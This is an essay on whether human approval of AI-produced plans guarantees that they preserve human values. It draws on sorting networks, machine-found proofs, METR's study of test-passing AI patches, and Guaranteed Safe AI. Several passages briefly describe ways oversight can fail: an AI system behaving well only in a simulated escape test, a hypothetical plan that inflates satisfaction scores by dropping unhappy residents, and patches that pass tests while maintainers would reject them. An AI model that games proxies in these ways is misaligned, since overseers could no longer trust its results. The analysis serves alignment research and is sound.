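# Is Human Approval of a Plan Enough to Show That It Preserves Human Values?

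## The approval test and the argument that it is not enough

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems act in keeping with what people want and value. One of the simplest proposals in the field is an approval test, in which people review each plan an AI system produces before it is carried out. The plan may go ahead if and only if it looks good to them. A plan can be a list of actions for an AI system to take, a design for a new AI system, or a policy that a government would follow on an AI system's advice.

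The test is meant to let only good plans through. A good plan is one that would actually preserve human values, whatever anyone thinks of it beforehand. "Preserve human values" is vague, and much depends on how it is defined. As a rough starting definition, a plan preserves human values if the resulting world still contains what people care about and people can still pursue it.

The approval test is appealing because nobody has written human values down in a form that a program could check a plan against. Approval seems to avoid this problem, since people can often recognise what they value even if they can't define it. The test also leaves the final decision with people, and it resembles practices that already work, such as programmers reviewing one another's changes before adding them to a shared product. Chatbot developers rely even more on human approval. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI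 alignment*, an essay from the early days of ChatGPT, describes the basic method behind such models, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as training on human raters' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and reports that it works "pretty well" for the models of the time. RLHF goes further than an approval test, since developers train the model towards whatever raters like instead of only rejecting what they dislike, but both rely on human judgement to identify good behaviour.

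The same essay predicts that RLHF will break down for models much more capable than people, because people will no longer be able to supervise them reliably. Another argument against relying on approval does not depend on superhuman models, and it starts with programs that sort lists.

### The talk and the comment

On 21 February 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth posted the first part of a recorded talk, *The Big Picture of Alignment*, on the forum LessWrong. Wentworth treats alignment as a search through every plan or design that anyone could write down. This space is enormous, and only a tiny part of it is compatible with human values. Wentworth sees the central challenge as getting enough information about human values to narrow the search to that part. Wentworth thinks it mostly doesn't matter whether the AI is a single dominant system, a tool, or an "oracle" that only answers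 questions.

Wentworth counts the information in bits, each of which halves the space being searched. If human reviewers approve one plan in every 1,024, their approval narrows the search by a factor of 2^10, which is ten bits. Those bits are information about what looks good to the reviewers, and they are information about human values only to the extent that looking good correlates with being good.

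A commenter on the talk went after this gap. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose a machine writes random text, and someone wants a program from it that sorts a list. Almost nothing it produces will sort, and most of it will not even be a valid program.
2. Now keep only the programs that look as if they work. The commenter holds that most of these fail too, because of a missing semicolon, say, or a case that the reader forgot to consider.
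3. Piling up further conditions does not settle the matter. A program can be valid, simple, pass several tests and look good to a person, and still go wrong on some unusual input.
4. The same applies to a popular safety check for AI systems, which is to run the system in a simulation and see whether it tries to break out. Good behaviour in the simulation is a proxy, a stand-in for the property that people actually want, and a system can have one without the other.
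5. Some of the conditions are ones that every correct program has to meet, such as being valid code. Being easy to understand is different. A program can sort perfectly although nobody can follow it.
6. So sorting correctly and looking correct to a person are separate properties, and the commenter expects the same of preserving human values and looking as if it will preserve them.

The commenter gives no count to support the "most" in step 2. No count is needed to decide whether approval guarantees anything, because a single exception disproves a guarantee.

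The commenter agrees with Wentworth that people can recognise their own values once they reflect on them, but distinguishes this from reading a plan for an AI that is supposed to preserve those values and thinking that it will work. The argument's carry-over to values depends on this distinction.

Even if human values are simply what people endorse on reflection, people can still approve a plan that fails to preserve those values, because they judge it by the outcome they expect, which may not be the outcome it would have. For example, a patient who knows they want to be free of pain can still choose the wrong medicine. Write o(p) for the outcome that a plan p would actually have, and V for the set of outcomes that preserve human values. Then p is a good plan exactly when o(p) is in V. A person who recognises their own values on reflection can look at an outcome and tell whether it is in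 V. But a reviewer sees only p, a description of steps, and has to predict where the steps lead. Call the predicted outcome e(p). The reviewer approves p when e(p) seems to be in V, so even someone with flawless insight into their own values will approve a bad plan whenever e(p) is in V and o(p) is not.

People are also less reliable at recognising a good outcome than the commenter allows. *The Big Picture Of Alignment (Talk Part 2)* covers what Wentworth calls the pointers problem, which is that the inputs to human values are latent variables in people's models of the world, meaning things they infer rather than observe directly. A parent wants a child to be happy but sees only that the child looks happy, so the parent may misjudge a finished outcome no matter how much detail they are shown. Wentworth considers this the most important single barrier to alignment. It further weakens the approval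 test, because reviewers can misjudge the outcome they predict as well as predict the wrong one.

### Two sets and four cases

To distinguish the possible errors, let A be the set of plans in a pool that the reviewers approve, and G the set of plans in that pool that are good. A plan can enter or leave A if the reviewers learn more, get tired or are replaced, but these changes don't affect whether it is in G.

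The approval test is sufficient if every plan that passes it is good (A ⊆ G), and necessary if every good plan passes it (G ⊆ A). A plan in A but outside G is a false approval, and one such plan shows that the test is not sufficient. A plan in G but outside A is a false rejection, and one such plan shows that the test is not necessary.

In the examples below, a city asks an AI system to plan the care of its elderly residents. "Good" here means preserving what the residents and their families care about.

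| Verdict | In fact | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve (in A) | Good (in G) | Correct approval | Each resident sees the same nurse every week. The reviewers like the idea, and it works out as they expect. |
| Approve (in A) | Not good (outside G) | False approval | The plan promises higher satisfaction scores. It achieves them by steering unhappy residents out of the survey, and the reviewers miss this. |
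| Reject (outside A) | Good (in G) | False rejection | The plan makes thousands of interlocking changes to rotas, routes and medicines. Nobody can follow it, so the reviewers refuse, although the residents would have done well under it. |
| Reject (outside A) | Not good (outside G) | Correct rejection | The plan ends visits to anyone who has never complained. The reviewers see the harm at once. |

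Either property is easy to get by itself. If reviewers reject every plan, their approval is a sufficient test, because A is empty and so contains no bad plans. Approval is a necessary test if they approve everything, since A then includes every good plan. Neither panel is useful to the city. The approval test is useful only if A and G roughly coincide, and anyone defending it has to explain why they would.

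Software testers know this pair of errors well. The programmer David R. MacIver describes testing a SAT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. MacIver's initial test checks that the solver is right when it answers "solvable", but it doesn't catch cases where the solver answers "not solvable" even though a solution exists. To catch those, MacIver suggests either comparing the solver's answers with those of a different solver or giving it only problems built to have a solution, so that any "not solvable" answer is a mistake.

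The approval test closely parallels the solver case, with a panel of reviewers in place of the solver and "good" in place of "solvable". Catching false rejections in MacIver's second way would require plans known to be good by some route other than approval, and anyone who had such a route would presumably use it instead of the approval test. False rejections are also harder to discover in ordinary practice than false approvals, because somebody carries out an approved plan and may notice the damage, while nobody learns what a rejected plan would have done.

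The chance to notice damage may also explain why approval seems to work so well in everyday life. At the talk, Rob Miles asked how people ever accomplish anything if things that both work and look like they work are so rare. One reader answered that people usually get many tries at unsolved problems, as when a team looking for a drug tests thousands of compounds and learns something from each. If that is right, some of the success credited to people's judgement comes from the trials that follow it. Reviewers who approve a bad software change can remove it the next day, but people have to rely far more on the approval test when a plan would be hard to undo.

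Another reader of the talk objected to treating "aligned" and "looks like it works" as yes-or-no properties. The objection is fair, because a plan can preserve most of what people value and lose some of it, and a reviewer can be seventy per cent confident. But the decision to go ahead is a yes or a no, so someone has to decide how much confidence is enough to approve a plan, and anyone judging whether that decision was right has to decide how good a plan must be. Changing these thresholds affects how many errors of each kind occur, but the two kinds remain distinct.

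### What an incomprehensible solution refutes

An incomprehensible solution is one that reviewers cannot follow, whether or not it is correct. A correct solution of this kind does not prove that human approval is insufficient.

If reviewers withhold approval from a program that sorts every list correctly because none of them can follow it, the program is in G but not in A. It is a counterexample to G ⊆ A, so it refutes the claim that approval is necessary. It does not refute A ⊆ G, the claim that approval is sufficient, because reviewers could turn away many such programs without ever approving a bad one. Refuting sufficiency requires a false approval, such as the approval of a short, readable program with a mistake that every reviewer overlooks.

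The commenter's wording makes it easy to confuse necessity with sufficiency. The commenter writes that "human values" should not be a strict subset of what a human says looks like it works, "due to incomprehensibility". In the notation above, G is not a strict subset of A. This denies that approval is necessary, and incomprehensibility is the right reason to give for it. The case against sufficiency comes earlier in the comment, which describes programs that look right and fail. Incomprehensibility probably adds to the confusion because it plays a role in both arguments. Reviewers may reject a correct program because they can't follow it, or they may approve a wrong one they can't follow because it passed a handful of tests.

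The claim that G is not a strict subset of A is also weaker than what the commenter seems to mean. G is a strict subset of A when A contains every member of G and at least one other plan. If the pool holds five plans, two of them good, and the reviewers approve exactly those two, then G equals A and is not a strict subset of it. The claim is therefore true even when the test is perfect, so it can't express what is wrong with an imperfect test. Incomprehensible solutions support the stronger claim that G is not a subset of A at all, which means that some good plans are not approved.

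The commenter rejects the natural picture in which G is a strict subset of A. If that picture were right, every good plan would be among the approved ones, mixed with some bad ones, and we could apply further tests to the approved plans until only the good ones remained. But if some good plans lie outside A, those plans are false rejections that further tests cannot recover. Requiring a plan to pass another test as well as approval may remove false approvals, but it cannot add any plans to the approved set.

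### The dilemma

Either failure can occur without the other, as the panels that reject or approve everything show. In practice, the two are connected by the plans that reviewers cannot follow, because reviewers must still approve or reject those plans.

If a panel rejects every plan it cannot follow, it will falsely reject the good ones among them, and these may be the plans most worth having. People ask a powerful AI system for a plan because they have not come up with one themselves. Been Kim's talk *Alignment and Interpretability* (2023) describes knowledge that machines have and people lack, and gives as an example move 37 in a 2016 game of Go between AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Kim calls the move beautiful, and says that players still discuss it and do not quite understand it, except perhaps in retrospect and with pages of detail. A panel that had to understand the point of each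 move before allowing it might well have rejected this one.

The example is limited because a game of Go ends with a score that shows whether the play was good, and a plan to preserve human values has no comparable measure. People may also be able to understand some plans that they could not have devised. Still, experts were puzzling over this one move seven years later, even though a single move is about as small as a plan can be.

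Reviewers who refuse every plan they cannot follow can still give false approvals, because they can misread a plan they believe they have followed. *What Is Code Review For* (2026), a programmer's essay, argues that code review is not for catching bugs, since people tire easily and are not particularly good at it. The essay cites guidance from the software company SmartBear that reviewers cannot concentrate for more than about 400 lines of code at a time. The figure concerns attention rather than understanding, and it is only a rough guide. But at that rate a program of 100,000 lines takes 250 sittings, and a reviewer who then approves it has followed each part at some point but never considered the whole program at once. Reviewers probably won't notice how blurred the line is between approving with understanding and approving without it.

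The alternative is to approve some plans without understanding them. The reviewers must then rely on test results, a trial in simulation, the record of the system that produced the plan, or that system's summary of what the plan does. All of this evidence has some value. If the imaginary panel had trusted AlphaGo's record, it would have rightly allowed move 37. But a bad plan can also have any of this evidence in its favor. A plan that does harm only under conditions absent from the tests will pass them. A system with an excellent record on small tasks may never have faced a task where its faults would matter.

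The dilemma does not depend on any particular sign. Suppose the pool contains a good plan and a bad plan that are alike in every respect the reviewers consider. Reviewers who decide consistently on that basis must give both plans the same verdict. If they approve both, they falsely approve the bad plan, so the test is not sufficient. If they reject both, they falsely reject the good plan, so the test is not necessary. Greater caution only replaces false approvals with false rejections. To avoid both errors, the reviewers need either further evidence that distinguishes the two plans or a pool that contains no such pair.

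## Correct programs and proofs that people cannot follow

For programs that sort lists, people can get the further evidence that this dilemma calls for, because they can state exactly what a correct result is. An exact statement of this kind is a specification. A program sorts correctly if, for every list that anyone could give it, it stops and returns a list that meets two conditions:

1. The output is in order, so each entry is no larger than the next.
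2. The output is a rearrangement of the input, with the same entries, each appearing the same number of times.

A sorting program must meet both conditions, because a program that always returns a row of zeros meets the first, and one that returns the list unchanged meets the second.

The conditions concern only a program's inputs and outputs. Two programs that return the same output for every input are equally correct, even if one is easy to read and the other is unreadable. The commenter on Wentworth's talk gives two examples of unreadable programs. One is a sorter in Brainfuck, a language with eight one-character commands, whose programs look like strings of punctuation. The other has 10,000 lines, most of which are redundant or cancel out. It might add 7 to every entry and subtract it again 3,000 lines later, and a reader who misses the subtraction will conclude that the program corrupts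 the data. Deleting the unnecessary lines would make the program readable without changing its outputs, so the long version was already correct.

The commenter's third example is a program that passes several tests but prints gibberish for some rare combination of entries, such as 84 followed by a number above 100 and then a prime above 13.

### Sixteen tests that are enough

For one kind of program, a modest number of tests settles the matter completely. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of compare-and-swap steps. The step (i,j), with i before j, compares the entries in positions i and j and swaps them if the larger one comes first. The steps are the same whatever the data. This network sorts four entries:

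(1,2) (3,4) (1,3) (2,4) (2,3)

The first two steps put each pair in order. Step (1,3) then brings the smallest entry to the front, and (2,4) sends the largest to the back. Only the middle two can still be out of order, and (2,3) fixes them.

A person can follow the network's five steps, but doesn't need to in order to check that it works. By the 0-1 principle, a network sorts every input if it sorts every string of zeros and ones. Four positions allow 2^4 = 16 such strings, so passing 16 tests shows that the network will sort any four numbers.

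The proof is short. Suppose a network fails to sort some list, so that its output has a larger entry b directly before a smaller entry c. Let f replace every entry greater than c with 1 and every other entry with 0. Since f never reverses the order of two entries, min(f(x), f(y)) = f(min(x, y)), and the same holds for the maximum. Each step of the network therefore gives the same result whether we apply f before or after it. If we apply f to the input and run the network, the output has a 1 where b was and a 0 where c was, which is out of order. So any network that fails on some list also fails on some string of zeros and ones.

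The principle needs all the tests, or nearly all. Suppose someone forgets the last step, (2,3). The shortened network fails on 0101, 0110, 1001 and 1010, each of which comes out as 0101, and it sorts the other twelve strings. A tester who picks four different strings at random will miss the fault if all four come from those twelve, and the chance of this is

C(12,4) / C(16,4) = 495 / 1820 ≈ 27%.

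Any thirteen different tests would certainly catch this fault, but other faults show up on fewer strings. Five of the 16 strings are already in order, and no network of this kind changes them, so a tester can skip those. The tester needs all the other eleven, because for each of them there is a network that fails on that string and sorts all the rest.

The number of tests also doubles with every extra position. Ten positions need about a thousand tests, but 64 need about 1.8 × 10^19, which would take nearly 600 years at a billion tests a second. For large networks, then, somebody has to find a proof.

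Where the principle is practical, the tester mostly needs to understand the method of checking, and doesn't need to know how the network sorts. The tester must understand the principle, whose proof takes one paragraph and covers every network, and confirm that the program is a network, which a computer can do by inspecting its form.

### Why tests cannot settle the matter for every program

The 0-1 principle holds only for programs that do nothing but compare and swap. A program that can do more could check the list for any number other than 0 or 1 and return gibberish if it finds one. It would pass all 16 tests and fail on almost everything that people want to sort.

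The same trick defeats any finite set of tests. Take a list longer than any in the set, and write a program that sorts every list correctly except that one. The program passes every test and is wrong. Adding the missing list to the set doesn't help, because there is always a longer one. (This is a limit on running programs, separate from the halting problem, which limits what can be worked out by analysing them.)

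Capping the length of the list makes the number of inputs finite but still unmanageably large. There are 2^320, or roughly 10^96, possible lists of ten 32-bit numbers.

Random tests can still show that failures are rare. If a program failed on more than one list in a thousand, it would have less than a 5% chance of passing 3,000 random tests in a row. But this estimate holds only for lists drawn the way the tester drew them. If the tester draws numbers from a huge range, the tests may never trigger a bug that appears only when two entries are equal, even though a school's lists of exam marks may trigger it daily.

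The commenter accepts that people can be highly confident in a program that is simple and passes a relevant range of tests. Simplicity matters because a special case takes extra code, which a reader would probably notice in a ten-line program but could easily miss in the 10,000-line sorter.

### Programs that came from search

Programmers have used machine-found code that nobody designed for decades. Massalin (1987), in *Superoptimizer*, described a program that tries sequences of machine instructions, shortest first, until it finds one that does the same job as a given piece of code. One of its finds computes the sign of a number x (−1, 0 or 1) in four instructions without a single jump:

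1. Double x, which pushes its sign bit into the processor's carry flag.
2. Subtract a second register and the flag from that second register, which leaves −1 if x was negative and 0 otherwise.
3. Negate the doubled number, taking the flag into account, which leaves the flag set unless x was zero.
4. Double the second register and add the flag.

This looks like nonsense at first, but anyone can confirm it by working through a negative number, zero and a positive number. Later superoptimizers automated this check. Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2013), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, used tests to steer a random search, then ran a separate validator to prove that the new code matched the old on every input. If the validator found an input where they differed, the system added that input to the tests.

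In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz and colleagues (2023) reported that AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system, had found a routine that sorts three numbers in 17 instructions, compared with 18 for the human benchmark, and one that sorts five numbers in 42 instead of 46. Engineers added AlphaDev's routines to a widely used C++ library. One of the savings comes from finding the smallest of A, B and C by comparing only A with B, which works because earlier steps have ensured that B is no larger than C.

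People understood that trick soon after they saw it. These programs are surprising, but they are too short to stay incomprehensible for long.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

Much larger examples came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a broad set of results from an internal model. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 372 problems and found that 42% of the results came with a complete certificate from Lean. Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people or AI systems write mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language. Its kernel, a small core program, checks that every step follows from the rules.

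One of the certificates was for Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns systems of equations of the form x − y = b, where the arithmetic wraps around at some large prime number. Khot conjectured that even when some assignment satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies just 1% is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. According to *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026), a survey that relied on AI readings of the papers, the Lean proof covers the full statement in 475 files and also proves the PCP theorem, an earlier landmark result, from scratch.

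On 7 October, therefore, a complete formal proof existed that humans barely understood. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reported that humans had apparently understood almost none of the released proofs. It quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, describing the paper as impossible to read without AI help and its central construction as "alien craziness". *Podcast about the Topic* (Aaronson, 2026) reported that by 30 October Moshkovitz had studied the proof closely with Khot, Johan Håstad, Dor Minzer and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and had given two whiteboard talks on it that week. Moshkovitz could now describe the new idea as "Hadamard with a noise test" and identify parts that other researchers might reuse. So a handful of the world's leading experts needed about three weeks, with AI help, to understand a proof that Lean had already checked.

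The same release contained a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard method dates from 1965 and takes on the order of n log n steps for n samples. The October algorithm lowered the power of the logarithm from 1 to about 0.9999999999999. On 24 November OpenAI followed it with a much stronger result for circuits built from weighted sums, which states that about n times the square root of log n operations are enough and that no such circuit can do substantially better. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, describes how a blogger called Ikesan rebuilt the Lean proof within a day. The build took about four hours on an ordinary Apple computer and turned up no gaps or added assumptions. The checker also rejected a statement that Ikesan had deliberately altered by changing an exponent from 1/2 to 1/3. By 1 December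 no specialist had published a review of the mathematics.

OpenAI also published a method for multiplying n-digit numbers in slightly fewer than n log n steps, which most experts had thought impossible. It builds on a 2021 algorithm by David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven, so hardly anyone was better placed to judge it than Harvey. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026), Harvey reported on 20 October that after two weeks of very hard work he understood only a small fraction of OpenAI's paper. He had given up reading it and questioned Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 about it instead, and had come to think the result plausible. He knew of no formal proof in Lean and wrote that one would greatly increase his confidence, as long as an expert had checked the definitions and the statement of the theorem.

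Other results became understandable sooner:

- **Matrix multiplication.** OpenAI's proof shows that n-by-n matrices can be multiplied in roughly n^(9/4) steps, but it gives no method for doing so. On 27 October Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, supplied one.
- **The exponential-time hypothesis.** In the last week of October OpenAI refuted this long-standing assumption about how slow any solution to a basic logic problem must be. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), could already point readers to simpler proofs by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali within days.
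- **The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture.** Turturean (2026), in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, presented an AI-written proof about the limits of quantum computers, which Lean had checked. Four researchers had received the proof and worked to understand it. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, laid it out in four main steps on 7 November, accepting weaker numerical bounds to make the ideas clearer.

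These cases show that a correct solution can be beyond human understanding when someone has to decide whether to rely on it, which is when the approval test has to work. They don't show that it can stay that way forever. A panel that had to understand the Unique Games proof before accepting it would have rejected a correct proof on 7 October, but might have accepted it in November.

With a Lean certificate, people only need to check whether the formal statement means what they think it means. Leech and colleagues noted on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed this for the released problems. The check can be easy. Another of OpenAI's results is that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that points exactly one unit apart always have different colours. Xie reports that the formal statement is one line long, while the proof is about 24,500 lines. But a certificate can also cover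 less than the announced result. For the Mahler conjecture, about the volumes of convex shapes, Xie found a Lean proof of only the symmetric case.

The release also included failures. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others by 10 October. Aaronson mentions a result on the Hodge conjecture, one of the million-dollar Millennium Problems, that was retracted because of a sign error. Such an error is easy to overlook in a long manuscript that otherwise looks right.

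### Does a proof that nobody has surveyed give knowledge?

Philosophers began arguing about such proofs after 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand cases and had a computer do the checking, which was more work than anyone could do by hand.

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko held that a traditional proof is convincing, can be put into formal logic, and is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can read and check all of it. The four-colour proof isn't surveyable. Tymoczko argued that anyone who accepts the theorem has changed what counts as a proof, because part of the argument is now an experiment with a machine. He imagined Martian mathematicians who revere a genius named Simon and come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Trusting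 a computer looks uncomfortably similar, unless people have independent grounds for thinking it reliable.

The computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made a different objection to formal proofs of software correctness that year in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, retell it, simplify it and use it in their own work, which brings mistakes to light. Nobody will do this for thousands of lines of machine-written logic about a payroll program. They thought that without this social process, a computer's report that a program is "verified" gives little reason to believe the program is correct.

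Paul Teller replied to Tymoczko in *Computer Proof* (1980) that surveyability was never part of what makes something a proof. People need it to check a proof, and a computer gives them another way to check. Similarly, whether a program sorts correctly is separate from whether people can read it. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, also in 1980, pointed out that ordinary proofs contain calculations, and that trusting a person's arithmetic also means trusting that the person calculates reliably.

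The general form of this reply is reliabilism, a theory of knowledge that Alvin Goldman set out in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). Goldman argued that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer can't retrace that process. For example, people know what they had for breakfast without understanding how memory works.

Working mathematicians already behave somewhat like reliabilists. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow admits to giving up on fully understanding the proofs of some famous results, including the original proof of the PCP theorem, and says that sometimes you have to trust the authors and others who have read the paper. Fortnow wrote about the exponential-time hypothesis in the later post, "I have not verified the proof myself", but called it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false.

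The reliabilist reply is convincing for Lean. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right that people rarely read machine-written proofs for pleasure, but the social process they valued can apply to the checker instead. The kernel is small and widely used, and anyone can rebuild a proof and try to fool the checker, as Ikesan did. Many people have a reason to look for errors in the kernel, because an error there would affect every proof that relied on it.

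Even so, people can learn from a reliable check that a theorem is true without learning why. Aaronson expects mathematicians to do many new things with the ideas in the October papers once they understand them. Reading every line does not guarantee understanding either. In 1985, as a new graduate student, Fortnow spent many hours on a manuscript by Håstad until every step seemed to check out. Fortnow's supervisor, Michael Sipser, then asked for the intuition behind the proof. "I had nothing," Fortnow recalls. Fortnow could check each step but could not see why the whole proof worked. Tymoczko's term "surveyable" covers both abilities.

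A panel deciding whether to rely on a result may only need to know that it is true. But a process is reliable only if it usually gets the right answer, and to check that, people need a way to tell what the right answer was. Lean's users can rely on the rules of logic for this, but reviewers of a plan to preserve human values have no comparable specification.

### When tests and human reviewers disagree

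Everyday software falls between formal proofs and plans for society because it has tests, but they cover only part of what its users want. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured how much tests and human reviewers disagree about code written by AI. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An automated grader runs tests on each patch, or code change, that an AI system proposes.

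METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, from three of the projects in the benchmark. Without being told whether a person or an AI had written each patch, they reviewed 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the tests, and 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score and scaled the AI results accordingly. After this adjustment, the AI systems still scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated grader. The maintainers would have kept roughly half of the patches that passed the tests out of the projects.

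The maintainers' reasons matter more than the total. Some patches didn't fix the problem or had bugs, and others broke something elsewhere in the project. If the maintainers were right about these, the tests had passed faulty code, just as the four tests fail to detect the missing step in the sorting network. Other patches had poor code quality; for example, they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Such a patch may work perfectly, but the maintainers still have reason to reject it because somebody will have to read and change the code later. Readability is part of what makes code belong in a project but not of whether it sorts correctly, so part of the disagreement comes from the maintainers using a different standard from the one the tests check.

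The results for the human patches suggest that the maintainers' verdicts are not fully reliable. The maintainers rejected about 15 of the 47, though their projects had already accepted all of them. Standards may have changed since, and the maintainers lacked some of their usual automated checks, but much of the difference is probably personal judgement. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that the tests in these benchmarks are often based on one human fix, so they can reject a different fix that works. METR looked for this error in a small sample and found it in only one of 27 problems.

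METR's figures cover AI systems from 2024 and 2025, the newest being Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so they are little evidence of how good AI-written code is now. The AI systems also had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments from the maintainers and try again. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. If it does, maintainers will see fewer clumsy patches, and the remaining faulty ones will be harder to spot by their style.

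## What a plan to preserve human values could be checked against

The maintainers in METR's study could compare each patch with a reported bug, and a sorting program can be checked against two short conditions. But there is no agreed standard for whether a plan preserves human values. People have tried to supply one by writing a formal definition of acceptable outcomes, by appealing to what we would approve of if we knew enough, and by looking for whatever produces human values.

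The sorting specification is right, because it captures exactly what people mean by a sorted list, and usable, because anyone can check a program's output against it. Definitions of human values seem to have only one of these properties. A formal definition is usable but may well be wrong, and nobody can apply a definition in terms of ideal approval, even though it is arguably right.

### Writing the definition down

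*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of AI systems, each with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's output would affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks, ideally by proof, that the output meets the specification according to the model.

As before, o(p) is a plan's actual outcome and V is the set of outcomes that preserve human values. Write M(p) for all the outcomes that the world model allows for p, and S for all the outcomes that the specification accepts. The plan is good if

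o(p) ∈ M(p) ⊆ S ⊆ V.

The proof covers only the middle step, M(p) ⊆ S. The left step holds if the model includes what really happens, and the right step holds if the specification accepts only outcomes that preserve human values.

The middle step is still useful because, as with Lean, reviewers need to understand only the checker, not the plan. Dalrymple and colleagues say the checker can be a few hundred lines of human-written code. A care plan with thousands of interlocking changes could then pass, even though a cautious panel would refuse it.

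The step on the right is harder. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) calls the distance between what someone informally asks for and what a program precisely does the "intent gap". The gap can occur even with sorting. If someone requires the output to be in order but forgets to require that it be a rearrangement of the input, a checker will certify a program that always returns zeros, and the proof will be valid.

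Somebody would notice an error in the specification for a sorting program within minutes. Dalrymple and colleagues give a harder example, a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, so a faithful specification needs a very detailed world model. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful, but then the verifier needs a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm. An easily measured proxy, such as the number of complaints, may track harm quite well until a capable system starts optimising for it.

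The paper ranks specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. The approval test belongs at level 1, where a pool of human judges relies on intuition. A level 7 specification encodes everything humans might want, in every context. Engineers routinely write specifications for much narrower properties, such as a robot not colliding with anything.

Designers can also make S deliberately small, so that it leaves out many acceptable outcomes but lets in no bad ones. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence by one of the paper's co-authors, describes how this might work for viruses. Predicting exactly how ill a virus would make someone is hopeless. But to guarantee that it can't infect people, it may be enough to model each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair could let it in. The defence concedes that this rule would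 also block some helpful gene therapies, which are false rejections that the designers knowingly accept.

It is hard to see how to do the same for human values as a whole. Rejecting a virus does little harm, because the world carries on without it. But a city that rejects every plan for its elderly residents is choosing to keep the old arrangements, which is not obviously safe because the residents will keep getting older and sicker.

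Critics have mostly questioned whether the model matches the world. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of the Perseverance rover's 2021 landing on Mars. Engineers used formal verification to show that the onboard software would run as designed, but they proved nothing about the landing itself or about what would happen if a transistor failed. Roughly half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to software, so perfect code would leave the other 80% in place. Zac Hatfield-Dodds says more bluntly, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that the framework hasn't solved the problem but only "moved it around a bit".

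The co-author replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts a temperature below 50 degrees is much easier to get right than one that predicts 43.7, and it is good enough if the specification only forbids overheating. In the notation above, M(p) can be large as long as it contains o(p) and fits inside S. Engineers can also monitor the running system and switch to a cautious backup when events fall outside the model's predictions.

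The guarantee need not be perfect, but it weakens with time, and preserving human values would take a great many steps. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe over n steps is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a thousand, that is about 99% for ten steps but only about 37% for a thousand.

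The two sides disagree less than their exchange suggests. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* presents the approach as safety engineering and says it is not a general solution to aligning AI systems with human intentions. The paper recommends the approach for electricity grids and supply chains, and advises against it for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended.

The main British programme built on these ideas has narrowed in the same direction. Run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder, it originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers" that verify its outputs. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that the programme would stop paying for specialised AI systems, since general ones were improving so quickly, and would invest more in tools for mathematical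 assurance. By May 2026, the programme's director, Ammann, considered timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely and had made cybersecurity the initial focus (*Safeguarded AI*). That seems sensible, because an earlier American programme had already shown that formally verified components could withstand sustained attacks by professional testers, even aboard a helicopter with a crew.

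Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend mostly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to audit. The machine-made proofs of autumn 2026 support this. AI systems settled famous conjectures that mathematicians had already stated, but no one has yet stated human values in a comparable way. Ammann wants the specifications to come close to what the people affected "would endorse on reflection", so a specification would be judged by whether those people would approve of it under better conditions.

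### What people would approve if they knew enough

Philosophers have long tried to define goodness by this kind of approval. Roderick Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) analyses moral claims as claims about how an ideal observer would react. This observer knows every non-ethical fact, can vividly imagine all of them at once, has no personal stake or biased feelings, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal person.

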